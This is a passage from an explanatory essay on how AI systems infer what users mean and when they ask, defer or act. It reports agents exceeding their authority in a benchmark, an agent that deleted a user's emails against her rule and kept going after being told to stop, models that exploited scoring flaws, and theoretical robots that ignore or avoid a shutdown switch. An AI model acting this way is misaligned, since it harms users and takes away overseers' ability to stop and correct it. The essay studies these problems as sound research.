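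The case for a good enough goal is strongest in narrow tasks where people are fairly competent. Christiano agrees that a simple model of human error has worked in such tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. A system that planned a city from its residents' behaviour would have to decide whether they commute far because they love gardens, because affordable flats are scarce or because they didn't foresee how tedious the drive would be, and each explanation would lead to a different plan.

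## How well do today's language models recover what users mean?

People can infer one another's goals because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want. A machine can't learn those assumptions from behaviour alone. Language models get them from the text they learn to predict, people's judgements of their answers and guidance that developers write.

Predicting text well requires some grasp of what people mean. Suppose someone pastes in an email and asks, "Can you make this shorter?" The literal answer is "yes", but in most conversations containing this question, a shorter email comes next, so a model trained on them learns to produce one. This training teaches the model what people usually mean by the question, but not what this particular writer wants, which may include keeping the apology in the second paragraph.

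Training on human judgements favours the answers that raters prefer, but the rater is often not the person who made the request. A rater who compares two shortened versions of an email has to guess what the writer wanted, and the model learns to match that guess. This works well for ordinary requests but less well for people who want something unusual.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The December 2025 version tells them to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. In OpenAI's example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such errors, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. It can also set aside an instruction that it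 suspects is a mistake.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats unstated standards as defaults, which apply until somebody overrides them. Some can be overridden implicitly, as when a user asks for a realistic pirate voice and so overrides the default against swearing. Others, such as truthfulness, can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these should not change because of a model's impression of what the user would like to hear.

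Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes a user's immediate request from the final goal behind it and from standards the user might never think to mention. It says Claude should read the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word meaning "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. A person who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably has the final goal of making the whole program work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. Unstated standards include staying in the same programming language.

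OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look past the literal wording of a request, but warn against reading too much into it. OpenAI relies more on listing defaults and ranking instructions by who gave them, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. The bug example is useful because it shows that a model can infer a goal without having permission to act on it.

OpenAI gives several reasons for writing so much down. Outsiders can criticise a public document and use it to tell whether a given behaviour is intended. A model rarely has full information about a user's situation or what the user will do with the answer, and greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make. The company accepts that its models don't fully follow the document. Training can lag behind revisions or accidentally produce the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every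 situation.

Written guidance is also a specification, so it can be incomplete or wrong. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published guidance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using language models as judges. Some results suggested possible faults in the guidance's wording. OpenAI runs similar tests with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and reports broad improvement over successive models, though a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. The published prompts involve only text, so they provide little evidence about how agents behave when they can delete files or send messages.

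### Letting a language model suggest the goals

Plan recognisers fail when a person's real goal is missing from their list of possible goals. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model both to add goals to the list during a conversation and to model the person.

Their system keeps a short list of possible goals in ordinary language. After each remark by the user, a language model role-plays a person with each goal, and the system records the probability the model assigns to the user's exact words. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The list always includes an "unspecified" goal, for which the model role-plays a person without being told what that person wants. If this goal explains the remark best, the system asks a language model to propose new goals.

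Suppose the list contains cocoa, noodles and the unspecified goal, with equal priors, and the user says, "I'd like something refreshing." If the probabilities of that sentence under the three goals are 2, 1 and 7 in a million (invented numbers), the posteriors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The unspecified goal has the highest posterior, so the system adds iced tea to the list. Suppose a person who wants iced tea would say the sentence with a probability of 20 in a million. With equal priors on all four goals, iced tea has a posterior of 0.67.

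The system can therefore recover from a list that lacks the right goal if the user's remark fits the listed goals badly. But someone who wants cocoa without milk may start by saying much the same thing as anyone else who wants cocoa. The existing cocoa goal would explain that remark well enough, so the system would have no reason to look for a more specific one.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping and a simulated household robot, and considered the results promising. However, a language model also played the users, which probably made their remarks easier for the system to predict. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses the same approach and includes a simpler variant that skips the probability calculation and asks a language model to choose the most likely set of goals.

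### Finding the goals a person left out

Sikes and Sreedharan tested how well language models name a person's goals when asked directly. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), making sandwiches for children (Childsnack), delivering packages (Driverlog), directing planetary rovers (Rovers) and pointing satellites (Satellite). In each problem, a person had a set of goals, about four on average, and a robot knew only some of them, about two on average. The person also had false beliefs about the starting situation and had written a plan that would work only if those beliefs were true.

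The language model received the robot's goals, the person's plan, and formal descriptions of the actual task and of the task as the person imagined it. It had to list all of the person's goals. The plan provides clues to unstated goals. For example, if it includes calibrating a rover's camera for a particular target, the person may want a photograph of that target.

The best result came from Qwen3.5-27B in the Rovers domain, where it found 75% of the hidden goals but named the exact set, with no goals missing or added, in only 52% of cases. A gap of about this size is expected. If a person has two hidden goals and a model finds each with a probability of 0.75, it finds both 56% of the time, and a few wrong additions lower the score further. The Rovers results cover only the 66 problems that Qwen finished within the time and length limits. In the Satellite domain, it found 55% of the hidden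 goals but named the exact set in only 12% of cases.

None of the models asked a question before answering. This is limited evidence that they tend not to ask, because the prompt required a final answer in a set format and no one was available to reply.

In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to write questions first. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was given the person's true goals and answered the questions. The models then tried again with those answers. The table shows how often two models named the complete set of goals, averaged over the five domains, for two slightly different wordings of the request.

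| Model and wording | Without questions | With answers to its questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, first wording | 18% | 24% |
| Gemma-4-26B, second wording | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, first wording | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, second wording | 23% | 24% |

The results behind the averages differ widely. Gemma rose from 11% to 47% in Blocksworld with the second wording, while Qwen fell from 52% to 37% in Rovers with the first.

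When the extra information made a model worse at this, the main reason was probably that the answers encouraged it to add goals the person didn't have. Qwen added such goals in 5% of its Rovers responses without questions and in 34% with them. The answers were also unreliable. DeepSeek sometimes falsely claimed that there were no goals beyond those already listed, or gave mistaken reasons for parts of the plan.

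On the other hand, DeepSeek often just listed the person's goals. In those cases the models only had to copy the list into the answer, yet even the best result with answers was below 50%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the models asked good questions, but it does show that they had trouble combining a direct statement of someone's goals with other material that partly conflicted with it.

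There is no human score for comparison, and some of the problems may not have had a recoverable answer, because a plan can produce several results that the person would have been equally likely to want. A model could find out which one they meant only by asking. The models were also fairly small, with open weights, and Sikes and Sreedharan leave paid models to later work. Their problems are written in a formal planning language with entries such as "on_b3_b4", so they test a rather different skill from understanding a request for help with an email.

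### What robots can't fill in

Ordinary requests leave out a lot, and people leave out more as the task grows. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks, such as putting objects into containers, and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Of the 750 instructions, those for tasks that involved moving one object averaged 9.1 words, and those for tasks with three or more moves averaged only 15.8.

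Xu and Wu break each move into an action, an object and a destination, and measure how fully an instruction specifies them. "Put the mug and the plate in the box nearest the window" covers two moves, and so six components. It mentions all six but names only four directly, the action and the object for each move, because a listener has to look around to identify the box. It also describes both moves in one phrase. As tasks grew from one move to three or more, the share of components that people mentioned fell from 0.95 to 0.74, and the share they named directly fell from 0.89 to 0.27. The share of required moves that they described separately fell from 1.00 to 0.21.

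A human listener fills these gaps with little trouble. Xu and Wu tested whether robots could too, using three robot policies, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They used 120 simulated tasks and varied only the wording of the instructions. The table shows the success rate of the strongest policy, π0.5, when the instruction described each move separately, with putting a banana in a bowl as the example.

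| Instruction | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
| Object and destination identifiable from the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| Outcome stated, without the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| Object and destination missing | "Put it away" | 26.9% |
| Only the intent stated | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

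The policy did well when it could find the missing detail by looking, but much worse when it had to infer the person's goal. It also did poorly on instructions that summarised several moves. On tasks that people could summarise this way, such as putting all the yellow objects in one bin, a summarised instruction cut the success rate from 23.5% to 13.1%. People summarise most when a task is long, which is also when the robots most needed the steps spelled out.

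Some of the failures on intent may come from ambiguous instructions rather than poor understanding. In one of Xu and Wu's tasks, the robot should put yellow objects in the left bin and blue ones in the right, but the intent version of the instruction is only "I want the objects sorted by color." A robot that put the blue objects on the left and the yellow ones on the right would follow this instruction but presumably fail the test. A person might do no better without a clue about which bin to use for each color.

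Most failures had nothing to do with intent, so a robot that puts the wrong thing in the bowl may have understood what the person wanted. π0.5 failed 62% of the time even when the instructions stated everything. The success rate of a second policy, π0-FAST, on tasks with several moves rose from 8.2% to 19.5% when it received the same complete instructions one at a time instead of all at once.

### How often agents exceed their authority

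Software agents have fewer physical difficulties, and the newest commercial models in these studies complete most of what people ask. But agents can also take actions the user didn't authorize while completing a task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of an agent that a user asks to diagnose a programming error and allows to consult a forum. The agent posts a reply there from the user's account, including sensitive code. It then reports the correct fix, so a test that checked only the fix would count this as a success.

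Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions the user did not authorise. Nothing in the test environment blocks those actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. The agent can also contact a simulated user, who refuses any proposal to overstep and answers questions but doesn't volunteer where the limits are.

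They tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. They ran each model at two settings, one with little reasoning and one with a lot. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. A language model judged the runs. A person checked 100 of them and agreed with the model in 97 about whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

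The tasks come from known failures and put agents under pressures that have led to overstepping before, so the result doesn't show that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. The figure could also be too low for these tasks, because it counts only the actions on each task's list and misses any overstepping that nobody anticipated.

Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate. Reasoning effort also made almost no difference on average, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. More reasoning should have reduced overstepping if the agents had mostly misread their instructions through carelessness, but not if they lacked information that only the user had, or if they understood the limits and gave them too little weight.

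In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their authority more often under innocent pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). This may be because developers have put a lot of work into making agents resist planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority, but their own comparison supports this only modestly. In 91 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear difference, at 17.9% with direct harm and 24.4% without.

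The harness also affected how often GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped. It did so in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. The tasks and the model were the same, so a model's ability to understand users can't explain all of its behaviour.

Unlike the models in the planning experiment, these agents asked questions, perhaps because they had a tool for it. They consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. Asking probably helps, since the simulated user would refuse an unauthorised proposal. But the researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask. They adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area, but some tasks may both prompt more questions and offer fewer temptations to overstep,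 which could explain part of the difference.

### Knowing what the user meant and doing something else

The 19.2% includes both agents that misunderstood their authority and agents that understood it and went ahead anyway, because the benchmark scores only their actions. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what each agent understood.

METR reported in June 2025 that models that had exploited a flaw in how a task was scored could say, when asked, that the user would not have wanted them to do so.

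Training on tasks with automatic scores rewards whatever raises the score, while training on conversations rewards sensible answers to questions, including questions about what users want. A model can become good at both without the answer it would give in conversation having much influence on what it does during a task. OpenAI describes a related problem in its account of the Model Spec, in which a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

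However, a model's later admission that it broke a rule doesn't prove that it knew it was doing so at the time. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent had followed this rule for weeks on a test inbox, but it began deleting emails when working on her real inbox, which was much larger. When she later asked whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had violated it.

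The agent may not have knowingly disobeyed, because it appears to have lost the rule when it condensed the contents of the inbox to fit its working memory. If so, it no longer had the rule while it was deleting, and its later reply may show only that it could recognise the rule once Yue had reminded it. But losing the rule doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

A more informative test would be to copy the agent's state just before it deletes the first email and ask the copy whether the user has approved the deletion. If the copy answers no and the original deletes the email anyway, the agent had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it. If the copy answers yes, the agent had lost or misread the instruction, and a system that always kept the user's rules in the agent's context might have prevented the mistake.

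## When should a system ask, hold back or go ahead?

Keeping a user's rules in an agent's context doesn't help when the rules themselves have two plausible readings. The system can then act on the likelier reading, do nothing, or ask. The best choice depends on how likely each reading is, how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble a question would cause:

value of asking = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

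Suppose one reading has a probability of 0.8. Acting on the right reading is worth 10, acting on the wrong one is worth −30, and asking a question first subtracts 1. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If the user answers correctly, asking first is worth 10 − 1, or 9, which is 7 more than acting now. If the likelier reading has probability p, acting now is worth 40p − 30, which is more than 9 only when p is above 0.975.

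Doing nothing is worth 0 in this example, so the system should hold back whenever p is below 0.75 and nobody is there to answer. Worst-case planning, which usually kept the robot out of the lava, is a more cautious way of holding back.

Whether the system can undo a mistake also matters. Suppose it could reverse a wrong attempt and then do the right thing, with the value of the outcome reduced by 2. A wrong first guess would then lead to an outcome worth 8, and acting now would be worth 9.6. The system should go ahead and show the user the result.

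### Choosing the question

A good question has an answer that the system can't predict but the person can give reliably. Mindermann and colleagues build this into *Active Inverse Reward Design*, which replaces a single written reward with a series of questions. Each question offers the designer several candidate rewards and asks which is best. The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

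information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the system knew the true reward

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and the designer would choose option A with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Asking her to choose then gains an average of 0.53 bits of information about the reward. If she would choose at random under both, her answer would be just as unpredictable, but the gain would be zero.

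In their example, Alice designs a reward for a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 more to avoid a stopover and $3 more to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in a training list, a nonstop one for $7, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later books her one. Ordinary inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best on the list. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that ignore stopovers. With the first, the assistant would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the second, an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but by picking the second reward she reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

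To keep the search manageable, the system starts with a pool of 100 rewards and works out beforehand how an agent would behave under each. It builds a question one reward at a time, always adding the one that raises the information gain most. After each answer, it updates its posterior using inverse reward design. This update takes less computation than the original method because the normalising sum covers only the few rewards in the question. In another type of question, the system fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the remaining one, two or three.

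Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights and on moving around a grid of objects to approach or avoid, with 20 questions per run. After as few as five answers, small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better choices in new environments than full inverse reward design did, although larger questions provided more information at first. Selecting questions actively worked substantially better than selecting them at random.

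However, the designers were simulated, and their choices followed exactly the human model that the system assumed. When the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features, it became confident but still chose badly in new environments. The questions also can't reveal a preference about something missing from the training environment, so they wouldn't have solved the lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues hope to address this by actively choosing the training environments too.

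A question can also have high information gain without being worth asking. If Alice's answer would reveal a lot about her taste in seats but not change which flight the assistant should book, the question would only waste her time.

### When coding agents ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested in *Ambig-SWE* whether coding agents ask questions when they should. They took 500 real software issues that contained enough detail for an expert to solve them, and used GPT-4o to write vaguer versions. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It answered questions using only the original issue, and said it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there.

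When the agents had to ask, all six models solved significantly more of the vague issues, with improvements of up to 74%, but still significantly fewer than when they had the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

By default, the agents almost never asked questions. In a second experiment, each agent received either the full or the vague version and could choose whether to ask. The table shows how often they made the wrong choice under a neutral prompt, which merely allowed questions, and a strong prompt, which called questions critical to success.

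| Model | Needless questions, neutral | Missed questions, neutral | Needless questions, strong | Missed questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt had the highest accuracy, at 89%. But accuracy treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad, while the example at the start of this section assigns a loss of 1 to a needless question and 7 to a missed one. Under those losses, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a moderately encouraging prompt would have had an average loss about a third smaller than Sonnet 4's, despite an accuracy of only 84%. It asked in 24% of the cases where no question was needed and failed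 to ask in 9% of the cases where one was.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents seem more likely to ask. The agents in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* consulted the user in almost a third of runs, though on different tasks.

The models also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions but gained only slightly more information than they did. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know. When Qwen 3 Coder was told which files to change, it still searched the code for them, so the answer was wasted. *Asking What Matters* (2026) aims to generate better questions, partly to reduce the burden on users.

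Users sometimes find it easier to choose between examples than to answer a question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe earlier systems that generate tests for the user to approve before writing the code. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping the first copy of each item or the last. For the list 3, 3, 1, both versions return 3, 1, so that test can't show which one the user wants. For 3, 1, 3, keeping the first copy gives 3, 1 and keeping the last gives 1, 3. The user can pick the right result even if they hadn't thought about the rule before.

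Other researchers have tried to make tests of agents more realistic. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) criticizes some interactive benchmarks for mainly testing whether an agent notices a missing detail. In its 75 tasks, simulated developers give new instructions as the work proceeds. *SWE-Clar* (2026) bases its tasks on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork.

### Agreeing on a specification first

An agent can also ask its questions before any work starts and write down what it and the user agree on. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for operating systems, where a small change can break a distant part of the system. One of its agents studies the existing code, asks the developer about anything unclear, then studies the code again with the answers in mind. It repeats this until it and the developer interpret the task the same way.

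The resulting document lists goals, non-goals, the parts of the code that may change and the checks the result must pass. In one example, the goal is to stop one group of programs from using up a shared pool of network labels, and a non-goal is changing how programs request those labels. Listing non-goals helps show whether an omission was deliberate, which inverse reward design has to infer.

In OSFoundry, one agent revises the agreed document when a review or the developer finds a problem. On 11 bug-fixing tasks in Linux, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex, a general coding agent running GPT-5.5. That comparison can't show how much its questions helped, because OSFoundry also has a library of specialist knowledge and a separate reviewing agent.

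### Assistance games

In all these methods, a person has information that the system needs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward at every step, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and watches what the person does.

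In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without separate rewards for teaching or learning. If the person wants coffee, the robot tries to get coffee for the person, whereas a robot that adopted the person's reward function as its own might try to get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person teaches a robot by making paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1 and initially considers every split equally likely. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a fairly strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person instead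 makes one of each, the items are worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, but a robot that interprets the choice as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50.

As with the detour around the rug, the robot has to read the gesture as the person intended, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their optimal solution assumes perfect coordination in advance. The games are also hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exponentially faster method that doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the person still taught, and the robot still gained from treating the person's behaviour as teaching.

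### The off switch

Letting a person stop an action is like asking them a question with two answers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a robot three choices. It can act at once, which is worth U to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximise U but is uncertain what U is. Its gain from waiting is

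gain = E[P(allowed | U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over what the robot considers possible. With the earlier numbers, U is 10 with a probability of 0.8 and −30 with a probability of 0.2. Acting at once is worth 2. A rational person allows the action when U is 10 and stops it when U is −30, so waiting is worth 8 and the robot gains 6.

A robot never loses by waiting for a rational person to decide, and it gains if it thinks the result could be either good or bad. But people make mistakes. In an example where acting at once is worth 2, waiting for a person who decides wrongly with probability e is worth 8 − 14e, so waiting is better if e is below 0.43. If the robot is 97% sure that the action is good, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 8.5% of the time, and if it is certain, it should not wait for anyone who might err.

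Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is best when

σ² × s > |μ| × P(override)

Here s is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action increases with its true value, and P(override) is the probability that the person will reject the robot's best guess. The robot therefore defers when it is uncertain and the person's decisions are informative. One example of a case where it shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly allows shutdown behaviour to vary with the circumstances.

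Designers can't guarantee deference just by making a robot very uncertain. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful to its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The result also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

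### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument for deference may fail when something in the robot is broken, which is when people most need an off switch. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54.

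The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the person wants. But both values it considers, 2 and 54, are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. If they order it to shut down, it treats the order as a human error. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. They never gain more than 2 in a game, so their average result is negative.

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's posterior is correct, so Carey's example doesn't contradict it. The example's error rate is invented, so we can't use it to estimate how often real systems would fail this way. But the example does show that a robot's uncertainty protects the person only if it allows for the mistake that was actually made.

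A robot with a hard-coded response to the shutdown command does better in Carey's game. The person orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 from sound robots and 0 from faulty ones, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that could avoid the place where the switch works would do so. A large reward for shutting down would make sound robots shut down too. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the robot would expect to earn if it carried on, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

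He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't show how. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game handles shutdown properly under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything the person has observed. These are demanding requirements for a safety measure meant to work when other things have gone wrong.

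### What obedience costs

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether a robot's freedom to overrule people is an advantage or a flaw. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that it is an advantage. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does what it expects to be best.

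In the earlier choice between left and right, a person who valued left at 2 and right at 0 picked left 88% of the time. An obedient robot would earn them an average of 1.76 per order. A robot that had learned the preference from many orders would always go left, disobeying 12% of the time, and earn them 2 per order. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two are equal only if the person is perfectly rational. A person who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from an inferring robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what they prefer.

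This changes when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with 10 features, a robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest including too many features rather than too few.

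They also find an advantage in using only the reward that best fits the orders, instead of averaging over the posterior. A robot that does this chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how reliable the person is. It also follows the person's first order whenever some possible reward would make that order the best choice.

That last property can be used to test for missing features. The robot obeys ten orders and checks how often its model, given each order on its own, would have led it to take the same action. If the model often disagrees with the orders, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Carey replies that a robot could pass such a test and still be wrong. If it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it will seem to predict the person perfectly and then keep choosing the bad one.

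Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err towards obedience for now. That seems right, particularly for orders to stop, because wrongly ignoring one can do much more harm than stopping unnecessarily, which usually leaves only one task unfinished.

### Interruptions, ignorance and leading questions

A system that considers each question separately can miss how much risk builds up. Suppose a task contains 20 independent ambiguities, and the system is 98% sure of each. With the values from the first example, the expected loss from each guess is 0.8, which is less than the burden of 1 from asking a question, so the system would never ask. But the chance that at least one guess is wrong is 33%, and the expected loss from all 20 is 16. A single message listing the 20 assumptions would be worth sending if the burden of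 checking it were less than 16, and it would interrupt the user only once.

Users don't always know the answer, but little is lost if they say so. In the first example, the user would need to know the answer only one time in eight for asking to break even. Guessing is much worse if the system treats the guess as correct. An answer chosen by coin toss would lower the expected result from 2 to −11, including the penalty for asking. A simulated user that admits ignorance, like the one in *Ambig-SWE*, can't show how often real users would guess. The system also has to use the answer well. In Sikes and Sreedharan's experiment, some answers made a model worse at naming the person's goals.

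A question can also steer the person towards an answer. If Muse had asked Matt Robb, "Shall I accept CA$10 for the keyboard?", he might have said yes without considering whether to wait for a better offer. "What is the lowest price you would take?" would let him name his own figure, but takes more effort to answer. A list of options has a similar problem if it leaves out what the person wants, because they may pick the closest option and the system may take that as their goal.

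Alice's flight question shows how to limit this. Both rewards she could choose from ignored stopovers, so a system that took her choice literally would conclude that she doesn't mind them. Active inverse reward design avoids this error by treating her answer only as a choice between those two rewards. An assistant that asks questions in ordinary language also has to keep track of the options it offered, and should let the user reject all of them.

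## What is there to infer when a person has no settled goal?

A user who rejects every option on a list may have a better one in mind, or may not yet know what they want. Questions and inference work best when the person already has a goal for the system to find. A person can lack a settled goal in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they can all produce a vague or inconsistent request.

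Someone who asks an assistant to book any quiet restaurant for eight o'clock has a settled goal that many restaurants would satisfy. Someone planning a new kitchen may not have decided whether they want an island. They would reject some plans on sight, so they aren't indifferent, but there is no answer yet for the system to discover. Another user tells an assistant to refuse all their requests for fast food, then months later tells it to ignore that rule and order a burger. A couple may share a thermostat that one wants at 18 degrees and the other at 22.

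Mistaking one of these cases for another leads to bad inferences. If two partners strongly prefer different temperatures and each sets the thermostat half the time, a system that assumes a single, noisily rational user will conclude that this user is indifferent between the two.

Ram and colleagues distinguish the restaurant and kitchen cases from each other and from the more familiar case in which a person has a specific answer in mind but hasn't said it. A follow-up question retrieves that unspoken answer, but in the kitchen case it may create an answer, and in the restaurant case it only wastes time. Open or still unformed goals accounted for a large share of the cases in the systems they reviewed. However, they classified what each design assumed about its users, so the review can't show how often real users are undecided.

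### Preferences that form when someone asks

The best-known evidence that people can construct a preference on the spot comes from a study of gambling choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot with about the same expected value (the average result over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

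After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But the students chose the long shot 49% of the time and asked more for it 88% of the time. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73%) later put a higher price on the long shot.

Random slips are a poor explanation for the reversals. If the prices reflected what the students really preferred, their choices must have been no more accurate than a coin toss. Yet the students rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not they later reversed it. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, so the prize has the most influence on the price. People have no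 such starting point when they choose between two bets.

In a later experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, after long explanations and reminders of their earlier answers. They still asked more for the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, compared with 83% in the first experiment. One student chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and priced the long shot at 500 to 650. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, he says he is satisfied with both his prices and his choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

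In a 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argued that people often form a preference in response to a question, rather than recalling one they already hold. This is a problem for any system that combines different kinds of evidence about a person by assuming that a single reward function explains them all. A system given only the students' choices would infer a slight preference for the safe bets, while one given only their prices would infer a strong preference for the long shots.

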